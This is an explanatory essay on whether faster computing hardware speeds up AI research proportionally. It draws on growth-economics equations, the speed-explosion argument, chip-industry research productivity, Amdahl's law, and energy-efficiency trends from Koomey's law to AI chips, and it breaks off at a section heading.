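# Does faster computing hardware speed up AI research in proportion?

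## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Artificial intelligence (AI) research needs a great deal of computing hardware. To train a model, such as the one behind a chatbot, a laboratory has computers adjust billions of numbers until the model performs well. Before that, its researchers test ideas on many smaller runs, most of which nobody outside the laboratory sees. Both activities use compute, the field's word for the amount of calculation available or used. Researchers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, and a machine's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

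Computers have become faster and cheaper for decades, at rates that look regular enough to extrapolate. This makes hardware trends attractive for forecasting when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Some of these forecasts assume that if computers improve k times faster, AI research produces its results k times sooner.

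It is reasonable to expect faster hardware to speed up AI research. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, distinguished four links between hardware and progress. Faster machines get more performance out of a given algorithm. Better software lets a system use more machines at once. Either improvement lets a system finish the same task sooner. Faster machines also let researchers run more experiments in a given time, which speeds up the search for better algorithms. Brundage left the size of these effects for later work to measure, whereas the rule of proportionality assumes that research speeds up by the same factor as hardware.

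### Two forms of proportionality

The claim is *proportional in level*, meaning that k times as much hardware makes research k times as fast. If this holds, a research programme that would need ten years on today's machines would take five years with twice as much compute and one year with ten times as much.

A forecaster may be making a weaker claim, about growth rates. The claim is *proportional in growth* if, when hardware or compute grows at half the rate, capability also grows at half the rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives a result of this kind for the task horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that an AI agent completes in half of its attempts. In the paper's model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, but doubling compute need not double the horizon.

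The difference is easiest to see with elasticities. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an elasticity as the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the other inputs stay fixed. If the output is a power of the input, the elasticity is the exponent. Proportionality in level therefore means an elasticity of 1.

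Suppose the elasticity of research speed to compute is 0.5, so that speed rises with the square root of compute. Doubling compute multiplies speed by 1.41, and the ten-year programme takes about seven years instead of five. Finishing in five years would require four times the compute, and finishing in one would require a hundred times.

Suppose some measure of capability again rises with the square root of compute, and compute quadruples every year. Capability then doubles every year. If compute slows to doubling every year, its growth rate, measured in doublings per year, halves. Capability then grows by a factor of 1.41 a year and takes two years to double, so its growth rate also halves exactly. The same would happen with any constant elasticity, such as 0.2 or 0.9. A claim of proportionality can therefore be badly wrong about levels and exactly right about growth rates, so evidence for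 the growth version does not establish the level version.

The literature states growth sometimes as a doubling time and sometimes as an annual factor. "Half the growth rate" means twice the doubling time, or the square root of the annual factor. The annual factor is 2 raised to the power of 365 divided by the doubling time in days. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper on the task horizon, uses a doubling time of 218 days, which gives an annual factor of 2^(365/218), or about 3.2. At half that growth rate, the doubling time is 436 days and the annual factor is about 1.8 (the square root of 3.2), not 1.6 (half of 3.2).

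### From hardware to research output

Between a better chip and a better AI system lie several steps, and the rule of proportionality skips over all of them.

Price-performance is the computing performance that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys. Multiplying it by a laboratory's spending gives the compute the laboratory has. The research organisation Forethought, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), identifies the same two routes to more compute: developers spend more money, or hardware researchers build machines that offer more for the same cost. If the price-performance of chips doubles while the laboratory halves its budget, its compute stays the same.

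The laboratory then divides its compute among training the models it will release, running experiments and serving users. The split matters because only experiments contribute directly to the search for better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, that final training runs took only about 10% of the compute OpenAI devoted to research and development in 2024, and experiments took the other 90%. If a laboratory uses all its new machines to serve paying customers, its research does not speed up, at least until it spends the revenue on more hardware.

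Experiments lead to better algorithms only if researchers design them and interpret the results. How far extra compute can make up for a shortage of researchers depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. There is no settled estimate of it for AI laboratories. AI capability then comes from combining algorithms with training compute.

Each link can weaken the effect, and the losses compound. Cunningham and colleagues represent such chains as arrows, each with its own elasticity, and multiply the elasticities along a path to get its overall strength. Three links of 0.8 give about 0.51, close to the square-root relationship in the earlier example, though no single link is especially weak. But compute improves capability by two paths, directly through training and indirectly through experiments and algorithms, and the strengths of parallel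 paths add up. Weak links along one path therefore don't determine the total effect on their own.

In the last link, *algorithmic efficiency* means the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If a laboratory can match last year's model with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. By one measure from Cunningham and colleagues, the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A laboratory that uses four times the training compute with algorithms three times as efficient has raised its effective compute twelvefold.

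Multiplying the two treats a better algorithm and a bigger computer as interchangeable, which may be wrong because some algorithms help mainly in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues work through an extreme case in which new algorithms add nothing until there is enough training compute to exploit them. In that case, efficiency measured at the largest scale overstates what researchers could achieve with fixed hardware.

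### The equation for producing ideas

To go from experiments to algorithms, most of this literature borrows an equation from the economics of growth. The economist Charles Jones proposed a model of this kind for whole economies in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), with researchers as the input. Whitfill and colleagues put compute in their place:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. E is experimental compute, the compute used for trial runs and other research. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".

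The exponent λ (lambda) is the elasticity of new improvements with respect to research input, holding the existing stock of ideas fixed. At λ = 1, doubling the input doubles the improvements. In *Growth and Ideas*, Jones (2004) expects λ to be below 1 for researchers, because some of them will duplicate each other's work. The same presumably applies to experiments, since a laboratory with twice the machines will run some trials that teach it little new.

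The exponent β (beta) governs how quickly progress gets harder as A rises. Past discoveries can help researchers by giving them more to build on, or hinder them because the easiest discoveries have already been made. If β is below 1, the help outweighs the hindrance, and each unit of research adds more to A than it used to. Even then, for any β above zero, the *percentage* growth of A falls if research input stays constant, and an exponential trend needs steady percentage growth.

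Dividing both sides of the equation by A shows why. The growth rate of A is then proportional to E^λ / A^β. For that fraction to stay constant while A grows, the top must grow as fast as the bottom. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of E, the bottom at β times the growth rate of A, and so

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E.

Steady exponential progress in algorithms requires steady exponential growth in the research input. If the research input E stays constant, algorithmic efficiency A keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage every year. In a toy example from Forethought, the first doubling of efficiency takes two research papers, the second takes six, and the third takes eighteen. A workforce that always writes one paper a month would need two months for the first doubling, six for the second, and eighteen for the third. To keep the doublings two months apart, the workforce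 would have to triple at each step.

Many growth models before and since Jones's paper assumed the alternative, β = 0. This is a very strong form of proportionality in level, in which doubling research effort permanently doubles the growth rate. Jones argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicts it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) later found, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, that American research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth stayed roughly level or fell. They estimate that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. This evidence is about economies, and β may well be different for AI laboratories, but it does put the burden of proof on anyone who takes β to be zero.

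The equation also shows that the effect of a change in hardware depends heavily on how hardware would have changed anyway. The table applies the equation to a programme that has a fixed target for A and would have taken ten years without the change in the left-hand column. β drops out of the calculation because the target is fixed.

| Change in experimental compute | Years needed if λ = 1 | Years needed if λ = 0.5 |
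|---|---|---|
| Constant compute; twice as much from the start | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| Compute doubling every year; twice as much from the start, same growth afterwards | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Compute doubling every six months instead of every year | 5.5 | 6.0 |

The middle row is surprising because a one-off doubling saves only about a year when compute already doubles every year. It gives researchers the compute they would have had twelve months later. Even if λ = 1, meaning that research speed is fully proportional to the level of compute at any given moment, the one-off doubling doesn't halve the programme's length. Faster *growth* in compute comes close to halving it for both values of λ, and closer the longer the programme runs. Economists make the same distinction between level effects and growth effects. In Jones's models, moving a larger share of people into research raises the path of the economy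 without changing its long-run growth rate.

Whitfill and colleagues get their proportional result by combining the Jones equation with the assumptions that the task horizon is a power of effective compute and that training and experiments keep constant shares of the total. The long-run formula then applies fairly soon after any change, because the input grows so fast that they estimate a half-life of months for the adjustment. Their most contestable premise is that compute alone drives algorithmic progress, which leaves out human researchers and rules out AI systems speeding up research on fixed hardware. When they add human researchers whose numbers keep growing as before, halving the growth of compute lowers the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Growth in the horizon is then only approximately proportional to growth in compute, and the size of the deviation depends on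 how much of the work the researchers do.

### Why two exponential series prove little

Most of the evidence on these questions consists of trends, which can easily mislead here. Any two series with constant growth rates form a straight line when plotted against each other on logarithmic axes, whether or not they are causally connected, and the slope is the ratio of their growth rates. For example, if compute doubles every year and some measure of capability doubles every two years, plotting capability against compute gives a slope of 0.5, which looks like an elasticity but doesn't show that compute drives capability. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's compute and the task horizon of its agents grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025. The causal claim in their paper comes from their model, and the trends would look the same if that model were false.

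Those lines could arise in at least two other ways. Capability may drive compute, since better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in one of their models. Or a third factor may drive both. Whitfill and colleagues themselves say that compute and research staff plausibly grow out of the same investment process. In that case, a plot of progress against headcount could look as convincing as one against compute.

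An experiment would resolve this. Cunningham and colleagues propose that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and researchers, but concede that this would be expensive. Their cheapest substitute is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The question about compute nearly restates the level claim, although the answers would be opinions.

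Failing that, the most informative years in a historical record are those when a series departs from its trend, because even decades of smooth growth in both hardware and research output don't test the claim in the same way. If hardware progress slows and research output keeps its pace for longer than any plausible delay, that is evidence against proportional growth in that case, unless some other input sped up to compensate. If output slows by the same proportion, that supports the claim, since output could have kept its pace.

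## Chip design: faster computers used to design faster computers

Engineers design chips on computers, and those chips go into the next generation of computers. If engineers worked faster in proportion to the speed of their computers, each generation of chips would take less time to develop than the last, and progress would keep accelerating.

### The speed explosion

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this process a "speed explosion". He supposes that computing speed doubles every two years and that AI systems as capable as human engineers take over processor design. These AI engineers run on the chips they design, so when the chips become twice as fast, the engineers do twice as much work in a day.

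Chalmers quotes a short statement of the argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 1996 web essay *Staring into the Singularity*. Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles every two "subjective" years of work. A subjective year is the amount of work an engineer at human speed does in a calendar year, however little time a machine needs to do it.

The first doubling takes two calendar years. The AI engineers then run at twice the speed and finish the next two years' worth of work in one. The third doubling takes six months and the fourth three:

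2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 4

The sum never exceeds four years because each doubling takes half of the time that remains. After the first two years, two are left. The next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes half a year. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, so in theory the speed exceeds any finite value. If the engineers moved to better chips continuously, instead of waiting for each doubling to finish, they would reach the limit after about 2.9 years.

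Chalmers does not expect infinite speed, because the laws of physics rule it out. But he thinks human thought is probably nowhere near the physical limits, so even a process that stops at those limits could go far beyond human capacity in a short time. He is much more doubtful about using hardware trends to predict when the first human-level AI will arrive, because he considers software the main obstacle. Yudkowsky had used hardware trends to predict a singularity by 2021, but he later withdrew both the date and the argument.

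The series holds only if research speed is proportional to hardware speed (λ = 1 in the equation for producing ideas) and each doubling takes no more work than the one before (β = 0). The history of the chip industry provides evidence about both assumptions.

### Solomonoff's version: more researchers instead of faster ones

Chalmers traces the argument to Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of machine learning. The mechanism there is slightly different. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that cheaper computers would supply more researchers, not faster ones. He gave the human community of computer scientists a size of 1 and let money add artificial researchers to it:

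dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

Here c is the size of the whole community, human and artificial, and x is price-performance. R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers. At R = 1 and constant prices, a year's spending would buy as much research capacity as all human computer scientists have. In the second equation, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff observed that the cost of computing halved about every four years, and he set A to 0.173 so that a community of constant size would maintain that rate. A community twice as large would halve the cost every two years.

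Cheaper computing buys more researchers, who make computing cheaper still, and c reaches infinity at a definite date. With R = 1, this takes less than five years. A smaller budget delays that date but doesn't prevent it. It takes about 11 years with a tenth of the money and about 21 with a hundredth.

Solomonoff estimated when this could happen and what it would cost. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would then have cost 100 billion dollars, but if the price kept halving, it would fall to 100 million dollars after 40 years. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on would lead to the "infinity point" in about 11 years, if somebody had worked out how to make the machines intelligent.

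He warned that an equation in science that produces an infinity has usually stopped being valid before that point, and he settled for a hundredfold expansion of the scientific community. He thought the weak assumption was that costs would keep falling exponentially. They had done so only because engineers replaced vacuum tubes with transistors and transistors with integrated circuits, and he admitted that belief in undiscovered technologies was a matter of faith. In an afterthought, however, he said he thought a machine with n times the capacity should be *more* than n times as productive, because its parts can exchange information far better than two scientists can.

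### What happened in the chip industry

Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, pointed out in 1965 that the number of components on the most economical chip had doubled about every year. He expected this to continue for at least another decade. In 1975, by then at Intel, he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. People have called the trend Moore's law ever since, and popular accounts often give the doubling time as 18 months.

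Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives a count of over two billion for the largest Core i7 chip. The count had therefore doubled nearly 20 times in 42 years, or once every 2.1 years. In 2015 Intel's chief executive said the doubling time had grown to about two and a half years.

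Transistor counts are not the same as speed, but engineers' computers certainly became thousands of times faster over those decades. The interval still grew longer. If design had sped up in proportion, even a thousandfold improvement would have cut a two-year interval to less than a day.

The industry also needed many more researchers to keep doubling chip density about every two years. In the published version of their study (2020), Bloom and colleagues added up what semiconductor firms and their equipment suppliers spent on research, then divided the total by the wages of highly educated workers to get an effective number of researchers. They measured research productivity as the growth rate of chip density divided by that number. Each doubling came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by the same factor. That is a decline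 of nearly 7% a year, or a halving every decade.

Without faster computers, productivity may well have fallen even more steeply. The benefit of better tools can't be separated from the growing difficulty of the problems using these figures. But if the benefit had been proportional to the computers' speed, the problems would have had to become thousands of times harder to offset it.

Yudkowsky suggests that Intel may have adjusted its research budget to meet the industry's expectations of Moore's law, however difficult the research was at the time. The steady doubling interval would then reflect a schedule more than a law of research, and better tools would have led to smaller budgets rather than shorter intervals. This is a fair point about the interval, but it gives little support to the idea that research speeds up in proportion to hardware, because the budgets grew.

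These numbers are very strong evidence against Solomonoff's second equation. He assumed that a community 18 times as large makes progress 18 times as fast. Chip density doubled every two years in the early 1970s, so on his assumption it should have been doubling about every six weeks by the time the research effort had grown 18-fold.

The same evidence changes the 1996 series surprisingly little. An 18-fold rise in research over the roughly four decades that the figures cover means that each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. If this continues while AI engineers double their speed each time, the second doubling takes 1.14 years instead of 1, the third takes 0.65 instead of 0.5, and the whole series adds up to 4.7 years instead of 4. The doublings still get shorter because the engineers' speed grows by 100% at each step, while the work required grows by only 14%. Even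 4.7 years may be too long, because some of the 18-fold increase probably went into duplicated effort, which is a problem when a workforce gets larger but not when it gets faster.

So the record is strong evidence against the idea that more researchers or better tools bring proportionally faster progress. It provides much less evidence about the effect of researchers who are themselves faster.

### Using computers and running on them

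Yudkowsky bases his reply on this last distinction. Human engineers produced the whole of Moore's law with brains that ran at a constant speed, even as their computers improved. The historical trend therefore shows what constant-speed researchers can do, but the argument concerns researchers who themselves get faster as chips do, which had never happened in the industry.

Yudkowsky recalls asking Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for extrapolating computing trends, about a chart Kurzweil had made. It extended the same exponential until a $1,000 computer had a billion times the power of a human brain. Yudkowsky asked why minds that powerful would still need the same time for each doubling. Kurzweil suggested, on the spot, that the difficulty of improving chips might grow at the same rate as machines' ability to improve them. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match. He argued that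 if chip-making had become hard enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers should already have fallen behind the exponential, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the difficulty jumped just as AI systems began to do the research.

He also considers the extreme case of a mind that runs a million times as fast as a human one and so does a year's thinking in 31 seconds. It is hard to believe that such minds would still take 18 months to develop the next generation of chips.

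This is a good answer to anyone who treats the pace of Moore's law as fixed by nature. But it defends the argument about AI engineers by conceding that faster computers don't speed up human engineers in proportion. On Yudkowsky's account, too, better machines make human researchers only slightly faster.

Yudkowsky (2008) had earlier guessed, in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, that the effect is slight. If Intel's engineers had to work with computers from 1998, he thought, the next doubling might take 19 months instead of 18. If they received sealed machines from 2018, it might take 17. Computing speed that doubles every 18 months grows about 100-fold in ten years, so a hundredfold change in the tools would change the pace by one month in 18, which implies an elasticity of about 0.01. If the engineers instead *ran* on the chips, six doublings of chip speed would make them 64 times as fast, an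 elasticity of 1. The estimate of 0.01 rests on an outsider's guess, which Yudkowsky invited anyone from Intel to correct, while the elasticity of 1 follows from the way he set up the example.

A reader of the post objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware, and that better simulation had made smaller transistors possible. Yudkowsky answered that Intel could link many old machines together at a tolerable cost, though he conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a problem. The objection is stronger than he allowed, at least when it comes to going back to older hardware. In 2013 he himself wrote that engineers needed computer assistance to design chips with billions of transistors. But while too little computing stops the work, more computing may add little once the design programs run well enough.

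The post was part of a late 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson doubted that tools which improve tools lead to runaway improvement at all. His example was Douglas Engelbart, the computer scientist who invented the mouse. Engelbart set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the tools had not made his team radically more productive, even at improving their tools. Hanson concluded that useful tools take thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

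Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. The team wasn't running on its own chips, he argued, so each improvement sped it up too little to produce the next one. This reply is consistent, but it means the strong loop has no historical example. Hanson complained that the model of researchers running on their own chips was very stark and left out things that even the simplest growth models contain.

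### Steps that faster engineers cannot shorten

One of the things it leaves out is the time needed to make the chips. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl made a point about computers with many processors that applies to any process with several steps. If a share s of the work becomes k times as fast and the rest stays as it was, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

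The denominator is the new duration as a share of the old one. If half of the work becomes a thousand times as fast, the new duration is 0.5 + 0.0005 of the old one, and the overall speed-up is a factor of 1.998. Making that half infinitely fast would raise the factor only to 2. If 90% of the work becomes a thousand times as fast, the factor is 9.9, and for 99% it is 91.

Amdahl's law also implies that a forecaster who extrapolates from the first improvements will expect far too much from later ones. The elasticity of overall speed with respect to k starts at s, so with s = 0.5 the first one per cent of improvement makes the whole process half a per cent faster. By the time k reaches 10, the elasticity has dropped to 0.09. Overall speed is proportional to k only when s is 1.

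In chip-making, s is clearly below 1. Once a design is finished, a wafer of advanced chips takes roughly three months to go through hundreds of physical steps in the plant. Engineers then test the first samples, and if they find a serious fault, they correct the design and the plant makes new samples. A new manufacturing process needs many such rounds, and sometimes a new plant, which takes years to build.

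The table compares four cases, each starting from a doubling that takes two years. In the last column, one of those years is spent making and testing chips, which faster thinking cannot shorten. The even split is only an illustration.

| Years needed for | Engineers at human speed | AI engineers, 1996 series | AI engineers, 14% more work per doubling | AI engineers, one year of each doubling fixed |
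|---|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second doubling | 2 | 1 | 1.14 | 1.5 |
| Third doubling | 2 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 1.25 |
| Fourth doubling | 2 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 |
| Ten doublings in total | 20 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 12.0 |

A fixed one-year wait for new chips changes the outcome far more than rising difficulty does. The intervals shrink towards one year but never go below it, so the growth rate at most doubles and there is no explosion. The AI engineers could use the wait to design several generations ahead, but they would not run any faster until a plant had produced the new chips, and they would be designing for manufacturing processes that nobody had tried yet.

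Yudkowsky takes this difficulty seriously. If astronomers thought twice as fast, he writes, they would mostly become twice as frustrated about telescope time, and faster thinking has no obvious use in a field that waits for particle accelerators. Mathematics, by contrast, is limited almost entirely by thought. He suggests judging which kind of field is more common by whether laboratories keep running at night. Most close so that the researchers can sleep, which implies that thinking time is scarcer than equipment. Where equipment is the bottleneck, as in astronomy, nobody would leave it idle overnight.

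By that test, chip-making counts against his 1996 argument, because the leading plants run day and night. He also considers the reply that investors would fund faster equipment as soon as equipment became the bottleneck. They probably would, but building it takes time, which adds the delay back into the loop.

By 2013 Yudkowsky no longer expected Moore's law to matter much to an intelligence explosion, because an AI system would do better to improve its algorithms or spread onto existing computers than to wait for new chips. He also noted that chips had hardly become faster at running steps in sequence since about 2004, when shrinking transistors stopped keeping power density constant. Most of the later gains came from running more steps at once. This helps an AI engineer think faster only to the extent that its thinking can be split into parallel parts. Otherwise, the added computing power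 is useful for running more engineers, as in Solomonoff's version, which has a poor record.

### AI tools in chip design

AI systems now do some of the design work. Google uses AlphaChip to arrange the blocks of circuitry on its own AI chips. The company says AlphaChip produces in hours a layout that would take human experts weeks or months, though other researchers have disputed how well it compares with conventional software. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write and test programs, had found a way to simplify an arithmetic circuit, and that Google had built the change into a forthcoming chip. Both results concern steps that come before manufacturing. AlphaEvolve's change improved the chip, but the result does not show that the chip arrived sooner.

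Release dates are a poor guide to how much design tools speed up chip development. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced in 2024 that it would release a new generation every year instead of every two. A company can release chips more often by having several design teams work on overlapping projects, even if each project takes as long as before.

Before production, chip makers must compute the exact shape of the photomasks, the stencils through which light prints each layer of a pattern onto the wafer. This takes a great deal of processing. Nvidia said in 2023 that its processors could cut the work for one mask from two weeks to a single night, a speed-up of more than tenfold. If this step lies on the critical path of a two-year development, the speed-up shortens the whole project by about 2%. The wafers still spend months in the plant, and a company without enough capacity still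 has to build another plant.

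## Computing per joule: a fifty-year trend that slowed after 2000

Better computers did little to shorten the interval between chip generations, but each generation still calculated far more than the last. One measure of that improvement is energy efficiency, the number of computations a machine performs per joule of electricity. Efficiency matters because a chip turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and heat limits how much it can calculate.

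### The series and its break

Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011), in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, tracked the electrical efficiency of computers from ENIAC, announced in February 1946, to the machines of 2009. For each machine, they divided the number of computations it could perform in an hour at full load by the kilowatt-hours it used. (A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, so computations per joule grew at the same rate.) Most of the speeds came from a historical dataset by the economist William Nordhaus, and the power figures came from measurements.

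Efficiency doubled every 1.57 years over the whole period, a trend now known as Koomey's law. It held across very different technologies. In the vacuum-tube era, up to 1958, efficiency doubled every 1.35 years. Progress was even faster while transistors replaced tubes, then slowed for a time. From 1975 to 2009, the efficiency of personal computers doubled every 1.52 years. The changes that made switches faster, such as smaller parts and lower currents, generally also reduced their electricity use.

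In 2011 the researchers fully expected the trend to continue and thought even faster improvement was possible, but they had not examined the years after 2000 separately. Koomey later reanalyzed the same data in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* and found that efficiency had doubled every 2.6 years after 2000. New figures from the chip maker AMD for 2008 to 2016 matched this slower trend almost exactly.

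The slowdown began nine years before the original data ended, but a single trend line through all 63 years hid it. Between 2000 and 2009, efficiency rose 11-fold at the new rate, compared with about 53-fold had the old rate continued. That fivefold gap is easy to miss in a series that rises more than ten-billion-fold, especially when machines from the same year differ by a factor of two or three. Anyone who extrapolates a long hardware trend should fit the recent years separately.

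Koomey and Samuel Naffziger of AMD wrote in the magazine Electronic Design in 2016 that the old rate, a doubling every 1.5 years, gives a 100-fold gain per decade, while the new rate, a doubling every 2.5 years, gives only 16-fold. They had rounded the doubling times. The unrounded figures give 83-fold and 14-fold, but either way the gain per decade is now about a sixth of what it used to be.

They also found that laptops' efficiency in typical use was still doubling every 1.7 years, because designers had cut the power that idle parts consume. This doesn't help an AI laboratory much, since its chips run almost non-stop. Full-load efficiency is the right measure for training and experiments.

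Supercomputers also fell behind the old rate. Prieto, Prieto and Escobar (2024), in *Evolution of computing energy efficiency*, found that the best efficiency among them doubled every 2.29 years from 2008 to 2023. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) follows the Green500, a ranking of supercomputers by efficiency. The top value rose from 4.5 billion FLOP/s per watt in late 2013 to 65.39 billion in 2023, which means a doubling about every two and a half years, and the last few lists showed no significant improvement. (A watt is a joule per second, so FLOP/s per watt is the same as FLOP per joule.)

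### Why smaller transistors stopped bringing the old gains

The old rate depended on a rule that Robert Dennard and his colleagues described in 1974. To switch a transistor, a chip moves electric charge on or off a tiny electrode. The energy this takes is proportional to the capacitance (the charge the electrode holds per volt) multiplied by the square of the voltage. Suppose engineers make every dimension of a transistor 30% smaller, roughly the step from one chip generation to the next:

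- The transistor takes up about half the area, so twice as many fit on the chip.
- Its capacitance falls by 30%.
- A lower voltage now produces the same electric field across the shorter distances, so engineers can cut the voltage by 30% as well.
- The transistor switches sooner, so the clock, the signal that paces the chip's steps, can run about 40% faster.

The energy per switch falls to about a third of what it was (0.7 × 0.7²). A chip with twice as many transistors, each switching 1.4 times as often, therefore performs nearly three times as many switches per second while giving off about as much heat as before. If a generation lasts two years, efficiency doubles every 16 months in this ideal case, slightly faster than it did in practice.

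Two of the three factors of 0.7 come from the voltage, so the old rate could not continue once the voltage stopped falling. Each transistor has a threshold voltage at which it turns on, and the supply voltage must be well above this to drive enough current. To keep lowering the supply voltage, engineers had to lower the threshold too. But a transistor below its threshold still leaks a little current, and the leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. In an ideal transistor at room temperature, it grows tenfold for every 60 millivolts the threshold is lowered.

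Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, cite evidence that power lost to leakage rose from about 0.01% of the power used for switching in chips with one-micrometre features to roughly 10% in chips with 0.1-micrometre features. (CMOS is the type of circuit in practically all modern processors.) Further voltage cuts would have increased this waste and overheated the chips. Koomey (2017), in *Our analysis of the electricity intensity of networks was published last month*, dates the end of the voltage cuts to about 2000, while other accounts date the breakdown of Dennard's rule to between 2005 and 2007. A new transistor shape later reduced leakage by orders of magnitude, but processors still run at roughly 0.7 volts.

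If the voltage stays fixed during the same 30% shrink, doubling the number of transistors and raising the clock speed by 40% makes the chip give off twice as much heat from the same area. Even if the clock speed stays the same, heat rises by 40%. Manufacturers therefore stopped raising clock speeds at a few billion cycles per second and used the extra transistors to put several processor cores on one chip, each running its own instructions.

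Shrinking transistors at a fixed voltage would double efficiency only about every four years. The measured doubling time was 2.6 years, so designers must have found other sources of improvement, some of which are visible in AI chips.

### AI chips: transistors, shorter numbers and specialised circuits

Epoch AI's *machine learning hardware* database covers more than 180 of these chips and is probably the largest public collection of figures on them. Epoch takes most of the figures from manufacturers' data sheets. It calculates efficiency by dividing a chip's peak speed by its thermal design power, which is the heat the cooling system must be able to remove. Real training runs reach only about 20% to 70% of peak speed, so the trend is more informative than the absolute values.

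For calculations with 32-bit numbers, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) gives a doubling time of 3.0 years for computing per joule. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* reports a doubling every two years for the leading chips. The latest overview, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), repeats the 40% figure but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years. These two figures are inconsistent, because growth of 40% a year means a doubling every 2.1 years, and a doubling every 2.7 years means growth of 29% a year. The overview's example fits the slower rate better. Nvidia's B200 chip from 2024 does about three times as much computing per watt as the A100 from 2020, which implies a doubling time of 2.5 years.

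| Source | Machines | Period | Doubling time in years | Gain per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koomey and colleagues | All types | 1946–2009 | 1.57 | 83-fold |
| Koomey | All types | After 2000 | 2.6 | 14-fold |
| Prieto and colleagues | Most efficient supercomputers | 2008–2023 | 2.29 | 21-fold |
| Epoch AI | AI chips, 32-bit numbers | 2010–2023 | 3.0 | 10-fold |
| Epoch AI | Leading AI chips | 2026 edition | 2.7 | 13-fold |

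AI chips have therefore not returned to the old rate, at least when the comparison keeps to one number format. But laboratories also switched to formats that store each number in fewer bits. Shorter numbers are less precise but take less energy to move and multiply, and AI models still work well with them. At the same time, chip makers added tensor cores, which are circuits that only multiply grids of numbers. A general-purpose processor uses much of its energy to fetch and decode instructions, and a tensor core spreads that energy over many multiplications.

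Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, shows roughly how much specialised circuits and shorter numbers each contribute to speed. According to Epoch AI, the chip is about 7 times as fast when it uses its tensor cores instead of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. That gain comes mostly from the specialised circuits, although the format also shortens the numbers to 19 bits. Using 16-bit numbers raises the factor to 15, and 8-bit numbers raise it to 30, so each of these two steps roughly doubles the speed. If the chip draws about the same power in every format, efficiency rises by the same factors.

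The remaining gain, a tenfold improvement per decade at a constant 32 bits, came in large part from better transistors, but also from improvements in general design. Across the chips in Epoch's data, moving to tensor cores with 16-bit numbers multiplied computing per joule by about 8 on average. A laboratory that made this move over a decade therefore got roughly 10 × 8, or 80, times as much computing per joule. This is almost exactly the gain expected from Koomey's law, but a factor of 8 came from a one-time change.

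Lowering number precision is running out as a source of gains because the number of bits can be halved only a few times. Formats have gone from 32 bits to 16, 8 and now sometimes 4. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and two more halvings would leave a single bit. Training is particularly sensitive to low precision because it adds up many tiny corrections, which rounding can wipe out, so developers often train at higher precision than they use to run the finished model. Epoch AI considers most of the easy gains used up by 2025 and sees little or no room for shorter formats.

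Specialised circuits gain efficiency by removing overhead, so those gains are limited too. Ho and colleagues calculate that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle. If a third of those transistors are used for these operations, that is still about ten times as many as a bare multiplier needs. Designers could remove some of this overhead, but the chip would then be useful for fewer tasks.

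### How much physical room is left

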